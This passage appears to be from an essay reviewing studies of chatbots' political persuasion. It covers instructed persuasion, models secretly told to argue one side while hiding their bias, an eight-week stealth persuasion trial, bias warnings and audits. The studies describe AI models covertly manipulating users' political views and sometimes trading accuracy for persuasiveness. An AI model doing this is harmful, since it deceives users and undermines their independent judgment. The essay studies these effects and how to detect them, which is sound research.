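Most experiments on persuasion test a chatbot that researchers have told to persuade. In one of the largest, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). People moved 8.3 percentage points towards the model's side, compared with a control group, when researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and 10.6 points when researchers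 told it to provide facts and evidence. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Tailoring the arguments to the individual made them less than a point more persuasive. Later training had a larger effect. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were the same size. The more persuasive methods also made the models' claims less accurate, so an owner who wanted a more persuasive chatbot might have to accept more false statements.

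Chatbots change people's views of candidates less than their views on issues, at least when voters know the candidates well. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in Nature in 2025 that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effects on opposing voters were around 10 points in Canada and Poland.

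Some models are also more persuasive than others. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive of the models they compared and Grok 4 was consistently the least. xAI has since released several newer versions of Grok, so that ranking may no longer hold.

In all these studies the chatbot argued openly for its side. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested something closer to an owner secretly instructing a model. They told GPT-3.5 to respond as a "radical right US Republican", as a radical left Democrat or as a neutral citizen, and to avoid words that would give this away. The 299 participants, half of them Republicans and half Democrats, did not know that the model might be biased. In one task, participants played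 a mayor dividing money between four services, asked the model for advice and then revised their budgets. The table shows the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, when the model's politics opposed the participant's.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
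| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The differences from people who used the neutral model were clearest on education for both Democrats and Republicans, on veterans for Democrats, and on public safety for Republicans. In a second task, people learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Democrats who used the conservative model became more favourable to conservative positions.

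The effects are large, but the conditions made opinions easier to change. Participants had little at stake in an imaginary city's budget, many knew nothing about the other topics, and almost half asked for the model's opinion on the budget. Fisher and colleagues also measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

### Chatbots that merely lean

Most chatbots are not instructed to persuade users, but their answers on topics such as gun control may still slightly favour one side. This kind of slant is more common than instructed persuasion, and the best evidence suggests that it has little immediate effect on users' views.

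Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, measured the positions of 43 models on several issues. They then picked the most conservative and the most liberal models on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, and had 1,523 Americans consider a proposal on each issue, in some cases after discussing it with one of these models for three minutes. They told some models to argue their side and others only to stay on the subject and behave naturally. Participants could not see which instruction their model had.

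The models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect. The estimate was −0.2 percentage points, a tiny shift away from the model's side. The models instructed to argue moved people 10.6 points more than the natural ones did. Given the margin of error, ordinary models could still have a small effect, as large as about 1.4 points judging by how the researchers' other estimates convert into percentage points.

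This result may mean that people heard a mild slant and ignored it, or that they heard no slant at all. Aldahoul and colleagues chose the models by their answers to survey questions that required "support" or "oppose", and a model that leans on such questions often gives both sides in open conversation, as GPT did in Sweden. If people heard no slant, the result would be less reassuring about a model like Grok, whose slant on migration appeared in ordinary essays. The experiment also covers only one short conversation per issue, so it can't show what a year of mildly slanted answers would do.

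Slanted models may also influence people more when they help with writing than when they answer questions. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which a writing assistant that favoured or opposed social media considerably affected the views people expressed in short essays. Fisher and colleagues also note that other studies of such assistants found no influence.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

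Between these extremes, an owner could quietly tell a chatbot to push one cause when the chance arises. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 people. They built a chatbot on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic and let people get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's existing opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else had the ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their opinion.

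Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also treated a question about a payment of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical ballot measure. The hidden arguments would have shifted the vote by about one percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

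The hidden campaign failed partly because the chatbot seldom raised basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page. When the subject did come up, the mentions were short, totalling a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People who received more of them were no more persuaded.

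This is good evidence against the fear that an owner could swing an election by adding a line to the system prompt. It is weaker evidence about an owner who changes the model's politics through training, since the researchers changed only the instructions and told the chatbot to be discreet. They also studied one subject that people rarely brought up, and a chatbot has a much better opportunity to persuade someone who asks directly how to vote than someone planning a holiday.

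### How many people ask about politics

Few people seem to give chatbots a chance to change their minds about elections. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults told the Pew Research Center they were using chatbots for election information. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults on October 12–18, shortly before the midterms, and those who used chatbots this way often wanted candidates' positions or a fact-check, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026).

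Broader questions produce higher figures. In April, 56% of adults told the polling company Verasight that they never use chatbots to learn about politics, which implies that up to 44% sometimes do (*Views on AI in elections*, 2026). In a May survey of 1,892 people by the polling firm Change Research, 15% of voters planned to get political information from chatbots. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, by caucusai, points out that a much larger share was likely to see AI-written answers in Google Search without choosing to use a chatbot.

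Conversation records suggest that even users who ask about politics do so rarely. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations. Politics, policy and social issues in the broadest sense came up in 5.75%.

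A rough calculation shows how much depends on the kind of slant. Suppose that Pew's 8% were also 8% of voters, and that all their chatbots favoured the same party. If 1% of these voters switched to it, the margin between the two candidates would change by 0.16 percentage points. If 10% switched, the margin would change by 1.6 points, enough to decide several close races. The true effect is probably nearer the lower figure or below it, because most chatbots do not campaign and Grok and GPT, at least, recommend opposite parties. It could rise quite quickly if more people start to ask, or if chatbots answer more bluntly.

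### Whether knowing about a slant protects users

People can often see a slant when asked to look for it. Americans of both parties did in the Stanford survey by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, which asked them to rate the answers. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, participants had other tasks to do, and only 54% of those with a biased model recognised the bias when asked afterwards.

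Fisher and colleagues found that people who noticed the bias were swayed about as much as people who did not. Awareness might still offer some protection, because the sample was small for this comparison and the people who noticed may have differed in other ways.

A later experiment tested awareness properly by assigning warnings at random. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, one group received no message, a second read that AI systems in general can be biased, and a third read that ChatGPT's training text was skewed towards the party they opposed. A fourth read the third group's warning along with facts about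 the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned of his donations to Democrats, and Democrats learned of his $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund.

Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The warning about training text reduced this effect by 23%, and the version that included Altman's politics reduced it by 28%. That difference is too small to show that mentioning the donations had any further effect. The general notice about bias made no difference, which suggests that the standard disclaimers companies put under the chat box may also have little effect.

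Disclosure can work if it says which way a chatbot leans, but most of the persuasive effect remained even with the strongest warning. The warning also made arguments less persuasive when they were correct by the standards of academic economics. DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to stay truthful, and their warnings made people argue back more. Someone who learns that a chatbot favours the other party may therefore reject its good arguments along with its slanted ones.

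The experiment complicates the argument that a company's candour lets users correct for its politics. Republicans and Democrats read opposite accounts of the same chatbot, and both became harder to persuade because they believed it was on the other side, whether or not that belief was an accurate guide to its answers. The study did not test what happens when people learn that a chatbot shares their politics. A conservative who reads that Gab's Arya is conservative might well become less sceptical of its answers.

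In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), the country people believed a model came from made no difference to how persuasive it was. Partisan dislike may make people more suspicious of a chatbot than foreign ownership does, though different experiments are hard to compare.

### What newspapers and television suggest

Economists and political scientists have studied owners' influence in older media for much longer. Slanted news can change votes. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. That effect is larger than the one Velez and colleagues found for hidden arguments, but Fox viewers watched political news for hours, while chatbot users mostly want help with things other than politics.

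It is less clear whether owners or audiences decide the slant. In 2010 Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared the language of American newspapers with that of members of Congress, treating "death tax", for example, as a Republican phrase and "estate tax" as a Democratic one. They found that papers mostly gave readers the slant they wanted. Readers' preferences explained about a fifth of the variation between papers, and the owner's identity explained far less.

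In 2019, Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain reached a different result for local television. They studied stations that Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large conservative owner, bought in 2017. After the sale, the stations' coverage moved to the right compared with other stations in the same cities, and national politics replaced some local politics. Their audience fell only slightly.

The newspaper result fits most chatbot companies fairly well. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have a commercial reason to avoid offending customers of any party, and no one has shown that their models follow their executives' politics. But a newspaper could suit its local readers, whether in Texas or Massachusetts, while a chatbot has customers in both states. It can satisfy them all only by staying bland or by adapting to each user, as OpenAI's model did in Timoneda's experiment. If competition rewards adapting to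 each user, slant will follow the audience even more closely than it did in newspapers.

Television is the better comparison for an owner who cares about politics, as Musk does. People watch local news partly for the weather and sport, and will put up with some politics they dislike. Chatbot users have even more reason to tolerate a slant if only about one conversation in 200 concerns an election. A programmer who likes how Grok writes code has little reason to leave over its answers on immigration. Bundling politics with useful services lets an owner slant answers without losing many users, but it also means that fewer users encounter the slant.

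### Whether users leave

Chatbot users have alternatives, but most use ChatGPT. Ground News' *Americans and AI 2026*, a summary of a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, reports that 49% of Americans use chatbots and 44% use ChatGPT, with fewer using Gemini and Copilot. About nine in ten chatbot users therefore use ChatGPT. Many may also use a second chatbot, which would make leaving ChatGPT easier than the figure suggests.

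Changing brands also doesn't always change the supplier, as with Truth Search and Perplexity. A person who dislikes OpenAI's politics may still read GPT's answers on a bank's help page or in a tool their employer chose, without knowing which company trained the model.

Some people do want to leave a chatbot for political reasons. DiGiuseppe and Robison describe "QuitGPT", a campaign among left-wing organisers that grew out of anger at AI companies' and executives' political donations. A boycott over donations punishes a company for its owner's politics, whether or not those politics have affected the product. It therefore does little to discourage slanted answers, and a company could respond by keeping its donations quiet.

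Velez and colleagues have the most direct evidence on slanted answers. Users whose chatbot secretly argued with them rated it as slightly more biased than users of the ordinary version did, and were less willing to keep using or recommend it. Their willingness to keep using it was lower by 0.113 standard deviations, or 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that companies could lose customers if they try hidden persuasion.

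That is possible, but the penalty looks small. The two groups sent about the same number of messages during the experiment, although this proves little because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found a similarly modest effect in the other direction, with Republicans somewhat more interested in using models instructed to be neutral. In both studies people stated their intentions, which usually overstate what people do, and nobody observed them switching chatbots.

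Competition therefore seems too weak to stop an owner who is determined to slant answers. It probably works better on companies that want to sell to everyone, but those companies have less reason to slant their answers.

Users may get more protection from outsiders who compare chatbots' answers over time. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so an auditor who sends the same questions every week could detect a change that no single user would notice. Convovo has already shown that small teams can find large differences this way, as have Bruinsma and colleagues. Such audits work less well when a company gives different answers through its app than through its API, or adapts answers to each user's history, because the auditor may never see what the chatbot told a particular voter.
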